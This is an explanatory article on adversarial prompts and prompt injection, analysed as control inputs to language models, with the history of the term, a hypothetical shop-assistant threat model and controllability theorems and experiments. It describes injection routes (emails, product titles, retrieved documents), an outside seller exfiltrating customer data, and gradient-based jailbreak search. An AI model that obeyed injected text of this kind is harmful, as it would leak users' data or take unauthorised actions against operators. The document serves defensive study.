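# Adversarial prompts as control inputs: what robustness to untrusted text requires of language models

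## How text reaches a language model and who writes it

A language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text by computing which words are likely to come next. The large models behind products such as ChatGPT do this well enough to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks through other programs. Training fixes the model's internal numbers in advance, so the passage is nearly all that changes from one request to the next. Anyone who writes part of the passage therefore has some influence over the output. An adversarial prompt is text that someone writes to use that influence against the people who run the model or rely on it.

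### One sequence of tokens

Software first cuts the text into tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines a token as an atomic unit of text or other data, "such as a word or piece of a word". Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. It repeats this step for each token of the reply. The context is the whole sequence given to the model at a given step, including any part of the reply already generated. Its length is limited. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds the limit, OpenAI cuts the history down to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not notice.

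To handle conversations, OpenAI trained its models further on input laid out as a list of messages, each with a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the company that builds the application, user messages from the person using it, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from other programs. Engineers usually call the standing instructions at the top the system prompt, whether they are in a system or a developer message. A system prompt might describe the business, set a tone and list subjects to avoid.

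Before a language model runs, software converts the separate messages in a conversation into a single sequence of tokens. In OpenAI's *harmony response format*, a guide for developers who use its gpt-oss models, the developer writes system, developer and user messages as structured objects, and a renderer turns them into tokens. The boundaries between messages are marked only by more tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these role markers as reserved vocabulary entries that the model learns to parse as delimiters. Their meaning comes entirely from training. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), an experiment on how role labels affect models' flagging of errors, lists the markers for each model because model families write the same role with completely different token sequences.

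A role marker is thus weaker than a file permission. An operating system contains code that blocks access to a protected file, whereas a role marker is just more input, which after training shifts the probabilities of what follows. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) set out to measure how large that shift is. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five different roles and trained simple classifiers to tell the roles apart from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening with the model gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning passages scored an average of 85% as "reasoning" with correct markers, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the whole conversation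 marked as user text. The style of a passage therefore affected its score more than its marker did, and the team found the same pattern for other roles and in other models. This matters for security because outsiders can choose the style of the text they write, even though the company controls the markers.

The labels also do not certify who wrote the text, a second weakness that better training would not fix. The application sets the role of each message, and OpenAI's definitions allow it to use the roles broadly. The user role is also "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". A developer may submit assistant messages that the model never produced, and a model accessed through OpenAI's API cannot detect whether there is an end user distinct from the developer. Even a model that followed every label perfectly would therefore depend on how the application had labeled each piece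 of text.

### Documents, tools and agents

Most business applications add text to the prompt that neither the company nor the user wrote for that request. One common method is retrieval. In *Prompt injection*, his long-running series of blog posts, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes it as a simple trick in which the software searches a collection of documents for fragments relevant to the user's question, then joins the fragments and the question into a single prompt.

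Willison also describes a case where this went wrong without an attacker. In June 2024, someone built a demonstration chatbot on the documentation for one of Willison's programs and asked it about the meaning of life. It replied as a witty gerbil. The documentation's release notes included a sample command telling a model to pretend to be one. The chatbot's search always returns its closest match, even a poor one, and it had put that command into the model's context.

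A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a web search or a database query. In the procedure OpenAI describes, a system or developer message lists the available tools and explains how to use each. The model generates a message addressed to one of them. The application runs the program, appends the result to the conversation as a tool message, and runs the model again on the longer context. This repeats until the model generates a message that ends its turn. The model only writes requests as text, and ordinary software carries them out. Some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are hard or impossible to undo.

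An agent is a system that runs this loop with some independence. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review of the field by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), gives a working definition: an agent receives a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks, acts through tools, observes the results and revises its plan, continuing until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. People check on the agent much less often than it acts. Each pass through the loop can add text that nobody at the company has looked at, and the model's next output may be an action. Syed and colleagues point out that agents routinely read web pages, emails and database records, and all of this text enters the same context as the system's instructions.

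### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Untrusted text is text in the model's context whose author the operator does not vouch for. Most of it is harmless, and the system usually needs it to do the task. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, write the input as a pair, x = (t, u), where t contains the user's legitimate request and the system's instructions, and u contains the untrusted content needed for the task. The system f produces an outcome y = f(x). Content in u may inform that outcome but cannot authorise a departure from t. An attacker leaves t unchanged and inserts an instruction into u, producing u′, in the hope that f(t, u′) will contain a violation: a false answer, a disclosure, or an action nobody asked for.

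In their example, a user wants a public announcement of a workshop, based on planning notes that give the starting time as 10 a.m. An attacker adds a line to the notes asking for an announcement that gives 11 a.m. A correct system has to take the time from the notes but ignore the added instruction. An analyst looking from outside can describe the input as the pair (t, u), but the model receives a single sequence, and role markers are its only built-in hint of where t stops and u starts.

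The name for this kind of attack, prompt injection, dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had published experiments in which he prompted GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a sentence from English into French. The sentence was itself an order to ignore the directions and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. It did so again when Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks of this sort. A day later, on 12 September, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In SQL injection, a poorly written program pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so text entered as a name can become part of the command. Developers were building GPT-3 applications in much the same way, by joining a fixed instruction to the user's text.

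Jon Cefalu found the flaw before Goodside did. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits him with reporting it to OpenAI that May. Ten days after Willison's post, Cefalu's company, Preamble, published its correspondence in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), which dates the first report to 3 May. Preamble's later company history, *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class*, adds that the company's patent application used the name "Command Injection".

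The analogy with databases helps explain the problem but not how to fix it. Programmers stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text to the database engine separately, so that the engine never interprets the text as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a language model with two such inputs, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a fuller explanation by David C, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It observes that a database engine is built to treat data and instructions differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far.

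Security researchers divide prompt injection by the route the text takes. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the system and tries to override the operator's instructions, as Goodside did with the translation prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system and leaves text where the system will pick it up while working for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and listed ways to deliver it. The attacker can put the text on a web page, in a social media post or in a code repository, where a search may retrieve it. The attacker can also email it to someone whose mail software passes messages to a model, or trick users into copying and pasting it into the system. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs against a job's requirements, where an applicant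 hides an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview.

A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. Willison objected to this in a March 2024 post, arguing that there is no injection unless someone has joined trusted and untrusted text. The distinction matters in practice because a jailbreak defeats the model's own training, while an injection attacks an application built on the model, so the damage from an injection depends on what the application can do. Making a translation service talk like a pirate is a nuisance, but an injected personal assistant might search its owner's mailbox for sales figures and forward them to a stranger. Willison concedes that the categories overlap. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, so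 an injection that overrides the system prompt also works as a jailbreak.

The terminology covers two different kinds of attacker. A user who attacks can see each reply and try again at once. A third party usually writes the text in advance, without knowing exactly what the user will ask, and may never see the result. But the third party's victim is often the user, who has done nothing wrong and has no reason to be suspicious. OpenAI's Model Spec addresses the third party by giving tool outputs and quoted text no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. Developers try to train this ranking into their models, with incomplete success. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged, but the new version lists third-party manipulation as one of three named sources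 of risk.

### A support assistant and its sources of text

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant. It reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, searches the shop's help articles, sends replies, and can issue refunds of up to £100 without staff approval. Each email opens a new case with a fresh context. The shop is the operator, and the customer who writes in is the user.

A customer writes that a £35 kettle arrived cracked. The application puts together the system prompt, the descriptions of the tools and the email, and runs the model, which generates a request for the order record. Software fetches the record and appends it. The model then requests the returns policy, a refund of £35 and finally a reply to the customer, and the context grows with the result of each call. By the end it holds text from all of these sources:

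| Text in the context | Who can write it | Does the shop vouch for the author? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop's staff; the model's supplier may add messages of its own | Yes |
| Tool descriptions | The shop's developers, or an outside firm that supplies a tool | Yes, if the shop has checked the outside firm's text |
| Subject, body and attachments of the email | Anyone who has the shop's address | No |
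| Earlier messages quoted or forwarded in the email | Their original authors, and the sender, who can alter them | No |
| Order record | The shop's software (prices, dates); the buyer (name, address, delivery note); the courier (tracking remarks); outside sellers (product titles, if the shop lists their goods) | Only for what its own software wrote |
| Help articles | The shop's staff; also customers, if the search covers reviews | Only for what its staff wrote |
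| Results of sending an email or paying a refund | The shop's mail and payment providers; a notice of failed delivery can contain text from the recipient's mail server | In part |
| The model's own earlier output in the case | The model, under the influence of everything else in the table | No more than for the text that shaped it |

The email is hard to classify because it is untrusted but is also the request that the assistant exists to serve. In the notation of Gong and colleagues, the boundary between t and u therefore falls within a single message. The customer is entitled to ask for a refund, but a sentence in the email saying that the shop has already approved one carries no weight, however official it sounds. In effect, the shop's instructions make up t, and the customer's wishes count as far as those instructions allow.

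A developer is more likely to misjudge the order record. The buyer wrote its delivery note in a free-text box, but the record looks like the shop's own text because it comes from the shop's database and arrives under a tool marker. Storing the note in the database did not vet it.

A dishonest customer can write an email designed to extract a refund that the policy does not allow, costing the shop up to £100 each time, and can send another if it fails. An outside seller can put an instruction into a product title, so that when an honest customer asks about a late parcel, the assistant emails that customer's address and order history to the seller. A stranger can also write in posing as a customer, which puts the stranger in the user's position, but the person harmed is another customer. In all email to the shop, the sender is the user, whereas in Willison's personal assistant the user is the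 owner of the mailbox and the sender is a third party. The same email can therefore be a direct or an indirect injection, depending on whose request the system is carrying out.

The shop deliberately starts each case with a fresh context. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, and Syed and colleagues warn that such notes can carry compromised information across sessions. If the support assistant kept notes, the table would need another row, and any customer whose email influenced a note could write to the context of every later customer.

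## The prompt as a control input

The support assistant's context mixes text from the shop, the customer, the courier and outside sellers, and each of them can change only part of it. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control, can describe this situation exactly. It studies how to bring a system, called the plant, to a desired condition by choosing some of its inputs. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues applied it to language models in *What's the Magic Word?* (2023). They wanted to understand prompt engineering, the search for wording that makes a model perform well, but the same mathematics also describes attacks.

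### A system that adds one token at a time

A system in control theory has a set of times, a set of possible states, a set of possible inputs and a rule that gives the next state. It can also have a readout, which picks out the part of the state that matters to an observer. Bhargava and colleagues fill in these parts for a language model as follows:

- Time is a whole number that goes up by one with each new token.
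- The state x(t) is the whole sequence of tokens in the context at time t. Any sequence of tokens from the vocabulary V is a possible state, and V* is the set of all such sequences.
- The input u(t) is either one token from V or nothing, written ∅.
- The transition rule adds one token to the end of the sequence. If u(t) is a token, the rule adds that token. If u(t) is ∅, the model supplies the token, drawn from the probabilities it computes for x(t).
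- The readout h(x(t); r) returns the last r tokens.

Here t is time and u is the control input, whereas Gong and colleagues used t and u for the trusted and untrusted parts of a prompt. The controller is whoever chooses u. The tokens the controller cannot change make up the imposed state, x₀.

A toy model small enough to work out by hand illustrates this. Its vocabulary has three tokens: "pay", "refuse" and "wait". It generates "pay" if its context contains more "pay" tokens than "refuse" tokens, and "refuse" otherwise, so it never generates "wait". Suppose the shop's staff have written "refuse refuse" and a customer then adds "pay" three times.

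| Step | Input | Source of the new token | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | refuse refuse |
| 1 | pay | Customer | refuse refuse pay |
| 2 | pay | Customer | refuse refuse pay pay |
| 3 | pay | Customer | refuse refuse pay pay pay |
| 4 | ∅ | Model | refuse refuse pay pay pay pay |

With r = 1, the readout after step 4 is "pay". If the customer had stopped after two tokens, the count would have been level and the model would have generated "refuse".

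Real models produce probabilities for the next token, so the same context can lead to different replies. Bhargava and colleagues remove this randomness by assuming greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. An assumption like this is needed because a GPT-style model gives every token a probability above zero, so random sampling could produce any text (Jiang and Haghtalab, *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, 2025).

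The scheme also covers more elaborate systems. A retrieved document or a tool result enters the state as tokens that the model did not generate. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the readout comes later.

### Reachable outputs and controllability

An output y, a sequence of r tokens, is reachable from x₀ if some control input leads the model to generate it. The reachable set R(x₀) contains all such outputs. Limiting the control input to at most k tokens gives the set Rᵏ(x₀), which is usually smaller. Including y in the control input does not count, because Bhargava and colleagues require the model to generate y itself. This distinction matters to the shop because it can lose £100 when the assistant generates a refund request, but loses nothing when an email contains the same words.

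In the toy model, with "refuse refuse" as the imposed state, an input of up to two tokens can produce only "refuse". With three tokens, the reachable set grows to include "pay". No input of any length can produce "wait". Of the nine possible two-token outputs, only "refuse refuse" and "pay pay" are reachable, because the first token the model generates adds to the majority that produced it.

A system is output controllable if, for every imposed state, the reachable set is the whole of V*. The toy model fails this test because of "wait", but an attacker doesn't need output controllability. The customer wants only "pay", from one imposed state, and can get it. Proving that a model is not output controllable is therefore no evidence that it is safe. An operator needs to know whether the reachable set from the imposed state in actual use contains any output that the system must not produce. Nobody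 can check all of V*, so Bhargava and colleagues also define a statistical version, k-ε controllability, for use in measurements.

Textbooks also define state controllability, the ability to bring a system from any state to any other. A language model cannot have it under this transition rule, because the rule only adds tokens. No input can turn "refuse refuse" into a context that begins with "pay". Because the customer cannot erase the shop's text, they have to add text that outweighs it.

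### Developer and attacker as controllers

The definitions don't specify who the controller is. Bhargava and colleagues mostly place the control input before the imposed state, partly because they have system prompts in mind, where a developer chooses the opening text and the model then has to handle whatever follows. In a footnote, they also allow the opposite order, in which someone prompts a model that already has an imposed system prompt.

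Security researchers start from the second arrangement. *AgentVisor* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, includes a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants and is able to do. The attacker cannot alter the system instruction, the agent or its tools, but can add text to the user's query or to the material that the agent retrieves. Put in terms of control, the developer's text has become the imposed state and the attacker's addition is the control input. The shop's assistant has at least three possible controllers:

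| Controller | Control input | Imposed state |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's developers | The system prompt | The customer's email, the order record and everything else that arrives later |
| A dishonest customer | The email | The system prompt, the tool descriptions and the parts of the order record that other people wrote |
| An outside seller | A product title | The system prompt, an honest customer's email and the rest of the order record |

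Their tasks are not equally hard. In the definition of controllability, the imposed state comes first and the input may depend on it. A dishonest customer is close to that position, since the system prompt stays the same between emails and the customer can adjust the wording after each reply. The developers have to choose one system prompt before anyone writes in, and it must keep the assistant within policy for every email that could follow. Even full output controllability would not guarantee that such a system prompt exists, because the definition allows a different input for each imposed state and the developers need one that works for all of them. The outside seller has a milder form of the developers' problem, because the product title has to work whatever the honest customer asks.

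Attackers also have less freedom than the transition rule allows, which lets the controller decide at every step whether to write a token or let the model continue. Bhargava and colleagues note that someone building a system generally has this choice, but someone using an existing one may not. For example, a customer cannot stop the assistant halfway through a reply and insert a word.

The attacker usually cannot read the imposed state either. In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) studied observability, which is whether an outsider can work out a system's state from its output. They found that a hidden system prompt makes the state unobservable, because different prompts can lead to identical replies and only the provider knows which one is in place. Probing can reduce this ambiguity. When they optimised the user's input to expose differences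 between one-token system prompts in GPT-2, the largest group they could not tell apart shrank to about 1% of the total, although they allowed the input to be any vector of numbers, which need not correspond to a word that a user could type. Secrecy makes a working input harder to find, but whether one exists depends on what the system prompt contains, not on whether the attacker has read it.

### The self-attention control theorem

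Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on a controller's influence over self-attention, the component of a language model that passes information between tokens.

The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. A self-attention layer multiplies each vector by three matrices, W_q, W_key and W_v, to give a query, a key and a value. To compute the output for token i, the layer scores each token by taking the dot product of its key with token i's query and dividing by √d_key, where d_key is the number of entries in a key. It then applies the exponential function to the scores and rescales the results to add up to one. The output is the average of all the values, weighted by these rescaled numbers.

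Suppose that the input consists of k control tokens and m imposed tokens, and that the controller wants the layer to output the vector yᵢ* at imposed token i. Let aᵢ be the output there when the control tokens are absent. Part of aᵢ lies along yᵢ*, and the rest, aᵢ⊥, is at right angles to it. The theorem states that no choice of k control tokens can produce the desired outputs if, for any imposed token i,

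‖aᵢ⊥‖ > k γᵢ, where γᵢ = (e^α / gᵢ) σ_v M_u and α = σ_q σ_key M_u M_x / √d_key.

The symbols have these meanings:

- ‖aᵢ⊥‖ is the length of the vector aᵢ⊥.
- σ_q, σ_key and σ_v are the largest singular values of the three matrices. A matrix's largest singular value is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector.
- M_u is the length of the longest control-token vector, and M_x that of the longest imposed-token vector.
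- α is an upper limit on the score between an imposed token's query and a control token's key.
- gᵢ is the sum of the exponentials of the scores between token i and each of the m imposed tokens. It measures how much weight the imposed text has before any control tokens arrive.

The proof compares what the imposed text and the control tokens each contribute to the output at token i. Let s be the sum of the exponentials of the control tokens' scores. Because the weights must add up to one, adding the control tokens shrinks the imposed text's contribution from aᵢ to aᵢ × gᵢ/(gᵢ + s). The control tokens take the remaining weight, s/(gᵢ + s), and none of their values is longer than σ_v M_u, so the length of their contribution is at most σ_v M_u × s/(gᵢ + s). The output can equal yᵢ* only if this contribution cancels what remains of aᵢ⊥, the part of aᵢ at right angles to yᵢ*, so it must be at least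 as long. Multiplying both lengths by (gᵢ + s) gives the requirement ‖aᵢ⊥‖ gᵢ ≤ σ_v M_u s. No score exceeds α, so s is at most k e^α, and the control tokens cannot cancel aᵢ⊥ if ‖aᵢ⊥‖ is greater than k e^α σ_v M_u / gᵢ.

Suppose all the singular values and vector lengths are 1 and d_key is 4. Then α = 1/√4 = 0.5, and e^0.5 is about 1.649. If there are 20 imposed tokens whose scores with one another are all zero, each adds e⁰ = 1 to gᵢ, so gᵢ = 20 and γᵢ is about 0.082. Suppose also that aᵢ⊥ has length 0.5. Six control tokens can cancel at most 0.495, so the desired output is unreachable. With seven, the limit rises to 0.577 and the theorem no longer rules the output out. As in the toy model, overriding a longer imposed text requires a longer control input. With 200 imposed tokens under the same conditions, the theorem would rule out every input of up to 60 tokens.

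The bound weakens quickly as the vectors get longer, because α appears in an exponent. If every vector in the 20-token example has length 3 instead of 1, and the imposed scores stay at zero, γᵢ is about 13.5. Since aᵢ⊥ cannot be longer than 3, the theorem excludes nothing, even for a single control token.

The result also proves only that some outputs are unreachable, so in the worked case the desired output may or may not be reachable with seven tokens. The target is one exact vector, whereas an attacker wants a particular word. Liu and colleagues note that infinitely many internal vectors lead to the same next word, so an attacker who cannot reach one of them may reach another.

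The larger gap is that the theorem covers a single attention layer. A full model stacks many layers and adds other components, and these can remove the limit. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that softmax attention, the kind described here, can leave a substantial set of outputs unreachable on its own. They also prove that every output becomes reachable once the layer has a standard normalisation step before it and a standard residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output. Normalisation bounds the size of the attention output, so a suitable input can bring the sum to any value. Their result assumes free choice of all the input vectors, which someone typing a prompt does not have.

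The order of the text also matters. The theorem's formula lets every token attend to every other, but in GPT-style models a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If the control text comes first, the proof still works, with gᵢ counting only the imposed tokens up to token i. If the attacker writes after the system prompt, the outputs at the system prompt's own tokens do not change. The attack works through the attacker's tokens and whatever follows them. The theorem does not cover outputs at the attacker's tokens, so an operator could not use it to certify that a system prompt will withstand an attack.

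### Steering between meanings

Earlier in 2023, in *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) had instead restricted the analysis to what they call meaningful sentences. They saw little interest in whether a model can reach gibberish, which makes up almost all sequences of tokens. Meaningful sentences are all those that one can make by cutting up, joining and completing fragments of text from the internet, including falsehoods and bad arguments that someone might have posted. A meaning is then a class of sentences that the model treats as equivalent, so "we have refunded you" and "your money is on its way" might count as one meaning.

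Their definition of control is probabilistic. A model is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text makes the model produce it almost certainly. For a chatbot, in which the user and the model take turns, they derive two conditions, the first necessary and the second sufficient. A user can set the last few tokens of the conversation at will only if the model can generate any token, given the right earlier context. A user is sure to have this power if changing one earlier token, with the rest held fixed, can produce any next token, and each choice produces a different one. The toy model fails the second condition, because no change to its context produces "wait".

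Soatto and colleagues assumed, rather than showed, that real models meet such conditions. They postulated that a well-trained model, viewed as a map between meanings, is effectively one-to-one and leaves no meaning out, so for each meaning some prompt leads to it with high probability. From this they conclude that an adversary could steer a well-trained bot to any meaning. They call the postulate "the most fragile element of our analysis", because testing it would need experiments on an infeasible scale. Nor does the conclusion follow from their formal definition of a well-trained model, which requires only that any sentence the model is likely to produce be meaningful. The conclusion needs the converse, that for every meaningful sentence some prompt makes it likely. The claim about adversaries is best read as a conjecture. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) likewise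 describes the result as a proof under strong assumptions.

Bhargava and colleagues object to the restriction because it excludes unusual inputs and outputs, which they think makes the results hard to use in practice. They quote Soatto and colleagues, who admit that the theory cannot predict the reachable set if someone feeds the model gibberish.

For security, the objection is right about inputs but weaker about outputs. An attacker who wants a refund does not care how the assistant words it, so grouping outputs by meaning makes sense. But attackers can send gibberish, and an analysis limited to sentences that someone might post would miss those attacks. One of the search methods that Bhargava and colleagues use came from earlier work on jailbreaks, in which a program swaps tokens one at a time until the model complies, whether or not the result reads as language. *Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent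 Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites the same line of work as evidence that short strings can reliably disrupt a model's trained behaviour.

Soatto and colleagues go further than Bhargava and colleagues on defence by giving the designer a control input too. At each turn the user chooses an input u, and the designer's software then chooses a second input v, which can depend on u and the conversation so far. The adversary tries to reach a toxic sentence in as few turns as possible, while the designer tries to maximise that number and change harmless conversations as little as possible. A simple example of v is a reminder to "be nice" added to the context. They also suggest simulating how a partial sentence might continue, so the software can step in before the harmful part. They argue for training the model on toxic text, since a model that has never seen any will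 recognise less of it.

A safeguard of this kind has an advantage over a fixed system prompt because v responds to what the attacker has just written. The system prompt is part of the imposed state, and an attacker can adapt to it. Soatto and colleagues state the designer's problem precisely but do not show that a successful safeguard exists. They do not expect a computable solution for current models without drastic simplifications, such as treating the dynamics as linear.

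### How far the analogy with classical control holds

The definitions of classical control carry over to language models, but most of its guarantees do not. In a car with cruise control, the state is little more than the speed. The controller continually measures the speed and adjusts the throttle, and engineers know the car's dynamics well enough to prove that the speed will settle near the target. Bhargava and colleagues list three ways a language model differs: its tokens and time steps are discrete, its state grows as tokens are added, and each new token comes from either the controller or the model, never both.

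Because prompts are made of discrete tokens, it is unclear what it means for two prompts to be "slightly different". Replacing one token can change the whole reply, whereas a small change in throttle produces a small change in speed. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* raises this problem for an earlier proposal to treat a series of prompts as an optimal control problem, noting that distances between texts are poorly defined and that the proposal does not guarantee the process will settle.

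The growing state matters most for prompt injection because an injected instruction stays in the context, unlike a gust of wind that slows a car only briefly. *Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs* describes a shift from single-turn jailbreaks to injected instructions that persist in long-lived contexts, retrieved passages and tool outputs. Liu and colleagues instead describe the state as a window of fixed length in which each new token pushes out the oldest. Control engineers call such a system deadbeat because, without new input, it loses all trace of its starting state after a fixed number of steps. Both descriptions apply to deployed systems, whose contexts grow up to a limit and then lose older text. But a running language model always receives new input, because its own output goes back into the window. An injected instruction can therefore shape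 a reply that continues to influence later replies after the instruction has dropped out. A plain sliding window would also discard the system prompt first, so Liu and colleagues give that prompt a separate, fixed slot.

In their review of the field, *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) classify prompting as open-loop control, in which the controller fixes the input in advance and makes no corrections. They conclude that current methods can steer a model but can't guarantee the result. A user who reads each reply before writing again gets feedback, but only once per turn, while the outside seller gets none.

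The last difference is that nobody can solve a language model's equations to determine whether it is controllable. For a linear system, one calculation on its matrices settles the question, but a language model's developer has no such test, despite knowing every parameter. Trying every input is also impossible, because even the 65,536-token vocabulary of the Falcon models that Bhargava and colleagues studied allows about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ different inputs of ten tokens.

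In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) draw inputs at random and record the model's outputs, which requires no knowledge of how the model works. They prove how many samples are enough to observe, with a chosen level of confidence, every outcome whose probability is above a chosen threshold. If the outcomes are just "allowed" and "forbidden", 368 samples give 95% confidence of seeing any outcome that occurs at least 1% of the time. Cheng and colleagues warn that this guarantee holds only for the distribution of inputs that the tester chose. If only a handful of ten-token strings produce the forbidden output, 368 random samples will almost certainly miss them, but an attacker who searches for them may find one. A tester can search too, but failing to find such an input does not prove that the forbidden output is unreachable.

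## Measuring how far prompts can steer a model

Nobody can try every input, so a tester can either search for one that produces a chosen output or sample inputs at random and record the results. Using search, Bhargava and colleagues (2023) found that a few well-chosen tokens can strongly control what a model generates next. Cheng and colleagues (2026) sampled inputs instead, and found that ordinary requests often fail to control even simple properties of a reply. These findings are compatible, but the difference matters for security because attackers search for inputs that produce the output they want.

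### k-ε controllability

Output controllability covers every imposed state and every output. To get something measurable, Bhargava and colleagues replace "every" with a dataset D of pairs, each made up of an imposed state x₀ and a target output y. A model is k-ε controllable on D if, for a pair drawn at random from D,

Pr{ y ∉ Rᵏ(x₀) } ≤ ε.

In other words, a control input of at most k tokens can produce the target for all but a fraction ε of the pairs.

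The toy model generates "pay" only when "pay" outnumbers "refuse" in its context. Suppose D pairs the imposed state "refuse refuse" with each of the three tokens. With k = 2, only "refuse" is reachable, so the smallest possible ε is 2/3. With k = 3, "pay" is also reachable and ε falls to 1/3. Longer inputs don't lower it further, because no input makes the model generate "wait". Removing the "wait" pair from D lowers ε to zero at k = 3 without changing the model.

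A value of ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which dataset it was measured on. The shop would want to measure it on pairs that combine its own system prompt with the actions it forbids, and would hope for a value close to 1. But even an ε close to 1 is an average over pairs, and a single reachable forbidden action can be enough to lose money.

### The 2023 experiments

Bhargava and colleagues tested Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, where the number is the parameter count in billions. All three are small or dated by the standards of 2026, and their developers had not trained them to refuse harmful requests. The imposed states were passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each passage, a program searched for up to ten tokens to put in front of it that would make one target token the most probable continuation.

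The program began with a single token and moved to longer inputs only when shorter ones failed. For inputs of up to three tokens, it tested every token in the vocabulary, kept the best one, and then tested every token in front of that one. For four to ten tokens, it used a search method from earlier work on jailbreaks. That method starts from random tokens, uses the model's gradients to estimate which swaps would raise the target's probability, tests a batch of those swaps, and keeps the best. One search took about two minutes on a data-centre processor for the smaller models.

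The team chose targets in three ways, and the program reached these shares of them with at most ten tokens:

| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that really comes next in the article | 97.16% | 98.64% | 97.00% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model rates likeliest | 89.39% | 85.49% | 85.71% |
| Any token, drawn uniformly from the vocabulary | 46.42% | Not tested | Not tested |

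The real next token is the easiest kind of target, because a model trained on similar text will often already assign it a high probability. That row also has the most data, with 5,000 pairs for each of the smaller models and 500 for Falcon-40b. The second row uses only 25 passages, or ten for Falcon-40b, each paired with 75 targets. The third row uses 616 pairs.

For the real next token, the logarithm of ε fell roughly linearly as k grew, so each extra input token removed about the same proportion of the remaining failures. Bhargava and colleagues leave open whether this continues for longer prompts and passages. The answer matters a good deal to the shop because its customers can write far more than ten tokens.

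### Why search gives a lower bound

When a search finds an input that works, the output is reachable, and anyone with the model can confirm it by running that input. A failed search is conclusive only if it tried every possible input, as the program does for one-token inputs. For ten-token inputs, the settings that Bhargava and colleagues report allow at most 34 × 768 = 26,112 candidates, out of about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible inputs for the Falcon models. The 46% is therefore a lower bound on the share of outputs that are reachable. Some of the other 54% may be unreachable, and some may be reachable with a better search or an eleventh token. The self-attention theorem does prove some outputs unreachable, but only for a single layer.

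Developers have little reason to expect that an output the model almost never produces by itself will be hard to force. Among the uniformly drawn targets that the program reached, the number of control tokens needed was almost unrelated to how likely the target was beforehand. Some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary became the most likely after four control tokens or fewer.

The prior probability P(y | x₀) describes the model's behaviour in one context. Adding a control input u creates a different context, and P(y | x₀) puts no general limit on the new probability, P(y | u + x₀). In the toy model, "pay" and "wait" both have probability zero after "refuse refuse", yet three tokens make "pay" certain, while no input ever produces "wait". In the experiments, targets that were already likely never needed the longest prompts. A high prior probability therefore suggests that an output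 is easy to reach, but a low one is poor evidence that it is hard to reach. Likewise, if the shop's assistant never issues an improper refund in a test on normal traffic, that is poor evidence that an adversarial prompt would struggle to trigger one.

For longer outputs, a counting argument puts an upper limit on the reachable set. Under greedy decoding, each input leads to one output, so the about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ inputs of up to ten tokens can reach at most that many of the 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible twenty-token outputs. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves more generally that if prompts grow more slowly than answers, some long answers cannot be reached.

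*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) obtains a similar limit for soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed straight into the model in place of tokens. A model computes with limited precision, so two soft prompts that are nearly the same give the same output. If each of m prompt vectors has d entries and length at most r, and q is the smallest difference that can affect the output, the model can produce at most (1 + 2r/q)^(dm) different sequences. The length of text that a prompt can reliably produce should then grow in proportion to m, and beyond that length the share of possible sequences that prompts can produce should fall sharply.

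To test this, Meyer and colleagues optimised soft prompts of one to five vectors on models of up to about three billion parameters, with 20 target strings for each combination of lengths. In the results shown for Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the success rate stayed high until the target reached a critical length, then dropped sharply. This critical length grew almost exactly linearly with m. The most refined version of their formula overestimated the growth by a factor of about 5 to 11, depending on the model. Passages from books stayed reachable at greater lengths than random strings.

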